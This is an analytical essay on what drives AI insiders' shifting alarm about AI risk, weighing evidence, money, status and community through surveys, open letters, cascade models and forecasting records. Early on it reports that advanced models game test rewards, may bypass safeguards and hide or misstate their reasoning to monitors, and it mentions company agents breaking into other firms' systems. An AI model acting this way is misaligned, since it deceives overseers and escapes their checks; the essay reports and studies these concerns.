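On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, according to Parekh. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted to stop training new models altogether, and some feared executives would put profit first.

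The employees described two technical problems. The first is that as models trained with reinforcement learning become more capable, they get better at earning a test's reward without doing what the test was meant to measure, and they may bypass a safeguard if that raises the score. The second is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Companies monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer for signs of bad intentions. If hidden or misleading reasoning becomes common, reasoning that looks harmless will no longer be evidence of good behaviour.

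Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that its staff were worried. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow more work on security.

The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether "many" means a tenth of the staff or most of them, and people who want a slowdown have the most reason to talk to a reporter. But there were more than two dozen sources, which is a large number, and the companies' answers were consistent with what the sources described.

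Parekh also suggested why insiders and the public see AI so differently. One research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes, in about 36 hours. At the highest list price of $40 per million tokens, that would cost about $1,250. The most expensive ordinary subscription costs $200 a month and allows about $2,500 of use, which is about $125, or three million tokens, every 36 hours. The researchers were therefore using roughly ten times as much AI as the heaviest individual subscriber, and using a model that nobody could buy. People who work with such systems may notice dangers that others cannot yet see, but they may also expect the rest of the world to change as fast as their own work has.

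Parekh also argued that the alarm could be useful whether or not it is accurate, because employees' worries may be the next best way to slow the industry if governments will not force it to.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) drew attention to Anthropic's own training delay. Amodei still thought a complete halt was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believed people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Some of the employees who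 spoke to Axios that month already thought the companies should stop.

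## What drives the shifts: evidence, money, status and community

Insiders' alarm grew in the summer and autumn of 2026, while AI was improving quickly, Anthropic was preparing to go public, and more than a thousand people in the industry were signing the same letter. Any of these could have changed people's mood, and the causes of earlier shifts are just as hard to separate. But evidence, money, status and community leave somewhat different traces, so the explanations can be compared.

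### Three tests

Timing is one way to tell these causes apart. If technologists respond to evidence, their expectations should shift soon after new results appear. If they respond to money, the shift should follow a grant, an investment or a wave of hiring. If they respond to status, it should come after respected people speak, and if they respond to community, it should come after people join or leave, or after friends discuss the subject.

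Another test is whether a statement runs against the speaker's interest. People who follow money or status will mostly say what profits them or pleases their colleagues, while people who follow evidence will sometimes say things that lose them shares, friends or the value of their life's work. Such a statement shows that the speaker is sincere, though they may still be wrong.

The last test is whether a shift in expectations spreads beyond the group where it began. Strong results should also persuade outsiders, including rivals and academics with nothing to gain. A shift that depends on shared employers, funders or friends should not spread beyond people with those ties. However, insiders who have seen a model that nobody else has seen should change their expectations before anyone else does. Until the results become public, outsiders can't distinguish this from a group talking itself into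 a belief.

The table applies the tests to five turns. The entries are judgments, and the last column gives what seems to have mattered most.

| Turn | Timing | Against the speaker's interest? | Did outsiders move? | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2001: Yudkowsky begins to fear AI | No new results, little money | Yes, he gave up his own plan | Hardly | Argument within a community |
| 2015: the worry becomes respectable | After a bestseller and a conference, while image recognition was improving | Mixed, since the worry now attracted grants | Partly | Status, then money |
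| 2023: public warnings | Within months of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Yes for Hinton and Bengio, unclear for executives | Partly: researchers expected human-level AI sooner but did not become more fearful | Evidence, then status |
| 2025: longer timelines | After corrections to a forecasting model and a disappointing launch | Yes for Karpathy and Sutskever | Yes, for several separate reasons | Corrected errors and disappointed hopes |
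| 2026: insiders ask for ways to slow down | After faster progress and the July break-in, but also before a stock-market listing | Yes for Coxon, mixed for executives | Partly, including some academics | Evidence, then status |

In 2015 the worry spread well beyond the guests at the Puerto Rico conference. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a review of campaigns by AI researchers, calls the conference a landmark and notes that several thousand researchers signed a set of principles after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Signing required little of them, so the number is better evidence that the subject had become respectable than that thousands of people had changed their minds.

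Timing is least helpful for explaining the alarm in 2026. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft documents for a public sale of shares. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and "Pacing the Frontier" appeared about a week later. The alarm followed a frightening result, but it also came while Anthropic was planning a very large sale of shares.

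Sam Altman's reaction suggests that the break-in changed his view. He had long favoured fast development, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said the company might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI had no share sale to promote that autumn, since its own listing had slipped towards the following year.

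### Changing minds and changing members

A group's average opinion can change because its members change their minds or because its membership changes. Suppose 100 people work on AI safety and, on average, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. Two years later, 200 people work in the field and the average is 19%. If the original 100 now average 12% and the 100 newcomers average 26%, only two points of the nine-point rise come from people who changed their minds. The other seven come from newcomers, who may have joined because they were already worried. A newspaper could still report that experts' fear had nearly doubled.

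The same arithmetic applies in reverse when worried people resign, as some did at OpenAI in 2024. Researchers can separate the two effects only by questioning the same people repeatedly. A few forecasting panels have begun to do this, but most surveys question a new sample each time.

Three surveys with similar questions show how much the answers depend on who is asked. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attending leaders in AI safety and related fields to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers.

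In March Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist who teaches there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

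| Group | When | People | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 50% | 51% |
| Harvard audience, after the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 70% | 57% |
| Authors of AI papers | Late 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |

The survey results are not directly comparable. The summit's question covered every cause of disaster, not only AI. The Harvard audience had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. They chose from ranges such as 40% to 60%, so their medians are range midpoints. The AI authors answered more than two years earlier.

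Even so, a public audience's median estimate for AI alone was twice the median that people who work on such dangers gave for all causes together. Only ten of the 89 audience members called themselves experts, and more were retired than were academics. If membership of the AI safety community were the main cause of high estimates, its leaders should have given the highest ones.

Choosing to attend a talk with that title seems to have mattered more. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the 2023 statement. When students at the same university surveyed 273 undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed with the same wording. The undergraduates were younger and answered earlier, but the size of the gap suggests that people who were already worried came to the talk.

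The summit had a selection problem too. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, circulated memos by leading figures who held those views, and then polled the guests. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. But the answers did not simply follow from the guests' careers. On average, guests leaned slightly towards putting less of the field's effort into the danger of AI itself taking over, and 43 of the 59 wanted more put into the danger of people using AI to seize power.

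The Harvard survey questioned the same people before and after an evening's talk. The average estimate rose by about six percentage points, and 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer raised it. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it.

The mood shifted during the evening even though no AI system had changed. The pattern is consistent with reasonable belief, because people learn more from an argument they are hearing for the first time than from one they already know. It is also consistent with newcomers wanting to agree with a persuasive speaker.

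### What the experts had heard

AI experts don't always know the arguments about AI's dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Field asked how well they knew eight terms from machine learning and AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Of those who replied, 21% knew that term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

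Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some regarded AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed people could always switch off a system that misbehaved. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two clusters also differed in which terms they knew. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know the term.

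Field suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Around a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in which Field took part. They knew the vocabulary and worried a great deal, so they alone could have produced part of the correlation. The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

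Field also tested whether arguments change minds by giving each respondent one of four short texts. The texts included a warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay from 2000 and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and very different texts had similar effects. The Forecasting Research Institute made a longer attempt, bringing together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk from AI. Neither the worried nor the sceptical moved much towards the other's view.

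Argument alone therefore seems to move newcomers more than people who have already made up their minds. Yudkowsky is an exception, but he spent two years working out the consequences of his own plan. When many experienced researchers change position within a few months, as in 2023 and 2026, the cause is more likely to be new results, a change in who belongs to the group, or a change in what people are willing to say.

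### A community with its own institutions

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues examined the AI safety community. According to an abstract from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, they argue that people drawn to effective altruism and the study of existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

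These activities reinforce one another. A student who reads about AI risk on a forum can get career advice there, take a job at an AI company, and then post research that attracts the next student. Members who move into companies, universities and government take the community's questions with them. None of this requires dishonesty. Van Lente describes much the same process in membrane technology, though the members here share a warning.

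In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that people wearing effective altruism merchandise had told her they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. She said some computer science professors took money from its donors to be released from teaching duties and saw it as just another grant. Ahmed and some of her colleagues also found members advising one another online not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. She wanted disclosure rules like those for research funded by tobacco companies.

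People can gradually adopt a group's opinions by liking the group or by taking its money. Both also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether two warnings are independent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, cites Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and on the risk of a "monoculture". To address this, it recommends that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check and challenge their claims.

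Monoculture is a real danger, but members of the community do disagree, and the community influences which questions they ask more than how they answer. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 specialists for their own opinions, leaving aside what others thought, and found more disagreement than expected. In the 2021 survey, staff at MIRI and OpenAI also gave very different estimates.

Academics helped to create this separate world. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they long treated the problem of giving AI the right goals as a fringe subject, and those who worried about it built their own forums and institutes. That freed them from academic habits that discouraged the topic, but they also lost some of the criticism that universities provide. The community's insularity is thus partly a result of its critics' refusal to engage, so it is harder to use as evidence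 against the community's beliefs.

### Company researchers and academics

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about the prospect of AI that can do AI research. Seven worked at companies training the most capable models, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked for other companies or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

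The most common reason, which 18 interviewees gave in some form, was that it would magnify every other danger. Seventeen feared that AI would improve faster than people could understand or regulate it. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 voiced doubts about explosive growth.

The groups differed over how hard the remaining steps would be. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path in which models get better at programming, then take over parts of research, and finally do all of it. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts cannot recognise such ideas in advance, which leaves nothing to train a model on.

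*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) summarises the interviewees' explanations for this divide. One is that people who already believe in the technology leave universities for the companies' salaries and research budgets. Another is that company researchers see the work up close. A researcher who had left one of the companies said the main difference was having seen how fast things had gone, and having heard arguments that progress would slow, which turned out to be false. The last is that companies exaggerate because they answer to investors and gain from hype.

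Status also works differently in companies and universities. Company researchers said their leaders raised the subject themselves and encouraged staff to discuss it. One thought academics kept quiet for fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who do not criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked "being a bit of a crackpot" in colleagues' eyes.

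Academic scepticism is therefore not a neutral standard for judging the companies' excitement. Junior academics who suspect that AI will soon automate research have reasons to keep quiet about it, as do company researchers who doubt it. Each group's public statements probably exaggerate how much its members agree.

Researchers in different countries can read the same papers, but their expectations seem to differ. A professor from China said that people there considered an intelligence explosion years away, and that Chinese companies mostly wanted to earn money from applications. Other interviewees described similar doubts in Germany and Britain. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest that Silicon Valley's culture has some influence on expectations there, in addition to the evidence.

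The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. They also deliberately sought out people who disagreed. They used Claude to help sort the answers into categories, although its maker, Anthropic, employed some of the people they had invited. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons people give, but not of how common each opinion is.

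Company researchers were more confident than academics that the path to automated research was clear. This does not fit the certainty trough, MacKenzie's finding that people who produce a technology can trust it less than committed users do. The pattern would predict caution among company researchers, since they produce the technology.

Part of the explanation may be that company researchers are also committed users, who write code with their own models every day and have staked their careers on them. Brown and Michael had noticed that one person can be both researcher and user. Academics who study AI without building the largest systems would then be the doubtful outsiders on the far side of the trough.

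Company researchers were fairly sure that AI would become powerful, but much less sure that anyone could control it. Their doubts about control fit MacKenzie's picture of producers who know how many problems remain. The officers and officials in his account had only one thing to be sure of, whether the missile would hit its target.

### Are senior staff more worried?

During the argument over Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," as Axios reported. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, noted that Marks was speaking for himself and not for the company. Marks gave no figures, and nobody has published a survey that compares employees' concern by rank, so the claim is one well-placed person's impression.

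If he is right, senior staff may be more worried because they know more. A senior scientist sees results from many teams and knows about models still in training, whereas a junior engineer may see only one component.

Recruitment could produce the same pattern without any difference in knowledge. Suppose a company's first 100 employees joined mostly because they feared AI, and 60 of them are worried. It later hires 900 people who mainly want interesting work, of whom 180 are worried. If the early employees fill the senior posts, 60% of senior staff and 20% of the others will be worried, even if nobody has learned anything on the job. This could well have happened at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety and which has since grown to thousands of employees.

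Marks's remark fits both explanations. Comparing promoted and unpromoted employees hired in the same year would help to tell the explanations apart, although a company may also promote people who share its leaders' concerns.

The claim also fits poorly with the certainty trough. Senior managers are heavily committed to the project but a step removed from the experiments, the position in which MacKenzie found the most trust. They may be as certain as he would predict that AI will become powerful, but Marks described doubt about whether their own methods can make it safe. He wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

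### Which way the money pushes

People who call the warnings marketing usually assume that money pushes towards alarm. In fact it pushes different people in different directions.

| Who | What they stand to gain | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with shares | A higher share price | Towards talk of powerful AI, away from talk that brings regulation or lawsuits |
| Executives before a listing | Investors' confidence and legal protection | Reassuring in public, but listing every danger in legal documents |
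| Large, established companies | Rules that newcomers cannot meet | Towards alarm |
| Non-profit safety researchers | Grants | Towards alarm |
| Academics | Grants and reviewers' approval | Mostly towards scepticism |

Evan Hubinger published his extinction estimate while Anthropic was preparing to go public. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people considered the estimate either a public-relations disaster or calculated "fear marketing". These interpretations imply opposite effects on the share price, and both seemed plausible at the time.

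Warnings of this kind usually contain a claim that flatters the company, that its AI is extraordinarily powerful, and one that embarrasses it, that it does not know how to control that AI. An advertiser would use only the first, but Hubinger's post contained both. Axios compared the post to an aircraft maker's head of safety giving passengers one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for its next generation of aircraft.

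Coxon's case is the clearest, because he left before his shares vested. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. In Fortune's view, this protected him from the charge of making millions from the listing while telling others not to. But he had been at Anthropic for only about four months, so he gave up less than someone who had worked there for years. Those who agreed with him but stayed kept their shares, so their warnings are consistent with either sincerity or self-interest.

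The companies' announcements as they prepared their listings ran against the theory that AI warnings are marketing. If fear sold shares, the company closer to listing should have sounded more frightening. But Anthropic, which was about to publish its prospectus, announced that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, while OpenAI, whose listing was further off, warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* expected both companies to alternate between optimism and caution, since they had to win over investors and reassure regulators at the same time.

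The incentive is reversed in legal documents. A company that warns investors of a danger is harder to sue if the danger materialises, so its lawyers have reason to list every risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would phrase the risk that their company might end civilisation. A prospectus that mentions extinction would therefore be weak evidence that anyone at the company expects it, just as the legal notice under Celera's confident press release in 2000 did not prove that its managers expected to fail.

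In September Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to list its shares by about the middle of October and might be valued at nearly $2 trillion. If investors would pay close to that after weeks of headlines about extinction, executives who warn about AI are not making a large financial sacrifice. A high price would not show that the warnings had raised it, because nobody can know what investors would have paid without them.

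Philanthropy creates a clearer incentive to see AI as dangerous, because a researcher who lives on grants for preventing an AI disaster would lose income if the danger turned out to be small. These grants grew quickly after 2015, and alarm about AI grew with them. The grants may have caused the alarm, or donors who were already worried may have funded researchers who were too.

AI safety lost a major donor in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had begun funding the field on a large scale that year through the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Alarm about AI still reached its highest point so far in 2023, which suggests that donors' money had not been sustaining it. Much of the alarm came from people like Hinton and Bengio, who did not depend on such grants. Before the crash, Ahmed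 had wondered whether the AI safety community would still exist a year later, and in 2024 she found it bigger than ever.

The comparison shows that the alarm did not depend on one rich backer. But Open Philanthropy and other donors kept giving, so it is unclear what would have happened if all of them had stopped.

Money probably affects who works on AI more than it affects what each of them says. High salaries draw people who believe in the technology to the companies, and grants draw people who believe it is dangerous to the non-profits. Each group then hears mostly from people who made the same choice.

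### How status can lead a crowd astray

People also learn by watching what others decide, and economists use a simple model to show how this can go wrong. People take turns choosing between two answers, such as whether or not a new AI method is dangerous. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues.

The first person follows her clue. The second person follows his own clue too, even if it disagrees with her choice, because the evidence is then balanced. If the first two choose alike, the third person can infer that both their clues pointed that way. She joins them even if her own clue points the other way, because it is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after her reasons in the same way, which creates an information cascade, where no one can infer a person's clue from their choice.

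The first two people have a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of both being right and a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of both being wrong. If one is right and the other wrong, their choices cancel out, and the next two people start again. The chance that the cascade settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15%.

That is better than the 30% error rate of a single person, but very poor for a large crowd. If a thousand people wrote down their clues separately and took the majority answer, they would almost never be wrong. A cascade of a thousand people is only about as reliable as a majority vote of five. There is an 82% chance that a cascade has begun by the time four people have chosen.

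A cascade is also fragile, because it can rest on two people's clues no matter how many others have joined. One strong piece of public evidence can reverse it. This may partly explain why the mood about AI's pace turned twice in the second half of 2025, first after one disappointing launch and then after three strong ones.

Real researchers have an advantage over the people in the model because they give each other reasons as well as verdicts. But they often rely on the same clues. Field's interviewees, for example, kept citing METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. If ten people believe that AI will soon automate research because of one graph, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence, and an error in the graph would mislead them all.

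### Silence and open letters

A cascade hides what people know. Preference falsification hides what they believe, and it can make a group's mood appear to change overnight.

Five engineers might all privately fear the system they are building but differ in how many colleagues must speak out before they will. If the first needs none, the second one, the third two, the fourth three and the fifth four, all five will speak once the first does. If the second engineer needed two instead, the first would speak and nobody would follow. Someone counting public statements would find five worried engineers in the first case and one in the second, although their fears are the same in both.

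An open letter can change which case applies, because it collects signatures before anyone has to speak out alone. Anonymous signatures show how many people agree without exposing them. Support from people still at a company may have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. One difference it noted this time was that Hubinger publicly backed him.

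But a letter can also start a cascade. To tell the effects apart, it helps to know whether signatures kept arriving in large numbers after the names were public, and whether people already held the opinion before the letter.

A copy of the list for *Pacing the Frontier* made on 28 July 2026 has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. By 9 September the total had passed 1,300, according to Nolan. The list therefore grew by about 15% during six weeks of publicity, less than one would expect if the famous names on it were persuading many others to sign. Colleagues may still have persuaded each other in private before the list appeared.

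Close to a quarter of the letter's signatories, 267 of 1,134, still withheld their names. Six of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter had stayed anonymous, so insiders may have become less afraid to speak, but thirteen people are too few to be sure.

Most employees did not sign. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers would include sales staff and others who may never have considered the question. Staff at all three companies had seen fast progress, but signing rates were higher at companies with a stronger reputation for caution, which suggests that recruitment or company culture had an influence.

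The best evidence that the letter revealed an existing fear comes from Field's interviews, conducted almost a year earlier. The interviewees were anonymous and had no list of colleagues' names to sway them, but 20 of the 25 already considered automated AI research one of the most serious dangers. Those at the leading companies said they discussed it regularly at work. The letter probably brought many such views into the open. But 25 interviews can't show how many of the nine in ten Anthropic employees who did not sign were also afraid.

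## How much insiders' mood tells us about what is coming

An outsider who accepts that people inside the AI companies are sincerely afraid still has to decide how much their fear should change her own estimate of the danger. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability from the eighteenth century, gives a way to do this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before learning something new, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

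### Alarm with and without danger

Suppose the outsider gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years unless its makers change course. She then learns that insiders are alarmed. She thinks there was an 80% chance that they would be alarmed if the claim were true, and a 40% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

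If she still thinks insiders had an 80% chance of being alarmed by a real danger, but a 70% chance of being alarmed without one, the ratio is 8 to 7. Their alarm then raises her probability of danger only from 10% to about 11%.

Recruitment, friendships and grants matter because they affect that second figure. Anthropic, for instance, was founded by worried people, so it would employ many frightened people whatever its models did. A change of mind among people who were already there is stronger evidence. The Google researchers who were shocked by the pace of 2026 had worked with AI for years, so their shock can't be explained by a change in who was hired.

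The rule also applies to calm. On the first set of figures, insiders had a 20% chance of staying calm if the danger were near and a 60% chance if it were not, so their calm should have lowered the outsider's estimate from 10% to under 4%. Someone who would have dismissed calm insiders as complacent, or as paid to stay calm, cannot then treat their alarm as strong evidence.

People who agree on the likelihood ratio can still reach very different conclusions if they start from different priors. A ratio of 2 raises a prior of 1% to about 2%, and a prior of 50% to about 67%. No one can measure the 80% and the 40% behind that ratio, because there has been only one AI industry to observe. They are judgments, but writing them down shows where two people disagree.

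### How many opinions are in a thousand signatures

The more than one thousand employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worked at a few companies, used the same models and read the same papers, so when one of them was wrong, others were probably wrong in the same way. Their signatures therefore should not be counted as independent evidence. If they were, even a likelihood ratio of 8 to 7 for each signature would, multiplied across all of them, make the claim practically certain.

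Statisticians can estimate how much this matters. Suppose n people each estimate something, their errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two people have an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average estimate is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The variance for m independent people would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

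effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of the 1,171 signatories have a correlation of 0.1, their effective number of independent opinions is 1,171 ÷ 118, or about ten. It is about three at a correlation of 0.3 and about 92 at 0.01. However large the group, this number never exceeds 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand more signatures would add less than a twentieth of an opinion, while one well-informed person whose errors were unrelated to the group's could add almost one.

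Ten independent opinions is only a rough figure, because nobody has measured how correlated AI employees' opinions are, and a signature is a decision to support a text, not an estimate. Still, ten independent opinions with a likelihood ratio of 8 to 7 each would together raise a 10% probability to about 30%. With a ratio of 2 to 1 each, they would raise it to 99%, which is a reason to doubt that one employee's opinion is that informative.

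Agreement between forecasting methods also calls for caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the RAND Corporation, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, and treated this agreement as a stronger signal than any one of them. But the survey respondents, traders and modellers had all used ChatGPT, and many had seen the same measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

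### Ninety-five old predictions

The other way to judge forecasters is by their record. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI comparable to a human mind. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range.

The predicted dates that Armstrong and Sotala compared were often fifty years apart. Among the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the other 33. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years ahead is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work sound important and will rarely prove wrong before their career ends. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive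 just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 forecasters gave a date within five years of their own expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task repeats, can be broken into parts, and above all gives them quick feedback. Human-level AI would arrive only once, and most people who forecast it will get no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of work, from progress that needs a new insight. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, and took its age as a sign that it would not be solved soon. An AI proved it fourteen years later, which supports their point that such dates are very hard to foresee.

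Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts did no better than anyone else, came from misreading a column in their own spreadsheet, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or somebody else's appeal to one. They took it to record whether the forecaster was an expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

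Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. The data were sparse, but the groups now looked different.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on general intelligence expected it soonest. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, published dates tend to be too early because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Both reasons apply to the staff of AI companies today, but neither shows how large the error is. AI Impacts still judged such predictions to be fairly informative.

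Some researchers still forecast "about twenty years." Those surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 24 years away. By contrast, RAND reported in early 2026 that some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within one to four years. These leaders will soon get feedback on their forecasts, which earlier forecasters never did.

### The persuasion tournament

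Forecasts that look only a few years ahead are easier to check. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics and the others superforecasters. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts.

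Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
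| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists had given each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. By Bayes' rule, that is evidence for trusting the specialists more about AI progress. All four results came from the same improvement in language models, so their combined weight is much closer to that of a single result than to the product of the four ratios, which is about 65.

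Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Forecasters who had underestimated AI had overestimated green technology. The specialists expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. People close to a technology therefore do not always underestimate it. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, as the formula for correlated opinions predicts when errors are at least partly independent.

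### Forecasting 2025

Around the turn of 2025, a website called AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would do by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, later scored the 421 people who answered. They resembled the younger part of the AI safety community. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts, and 73% reported some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

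| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
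| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

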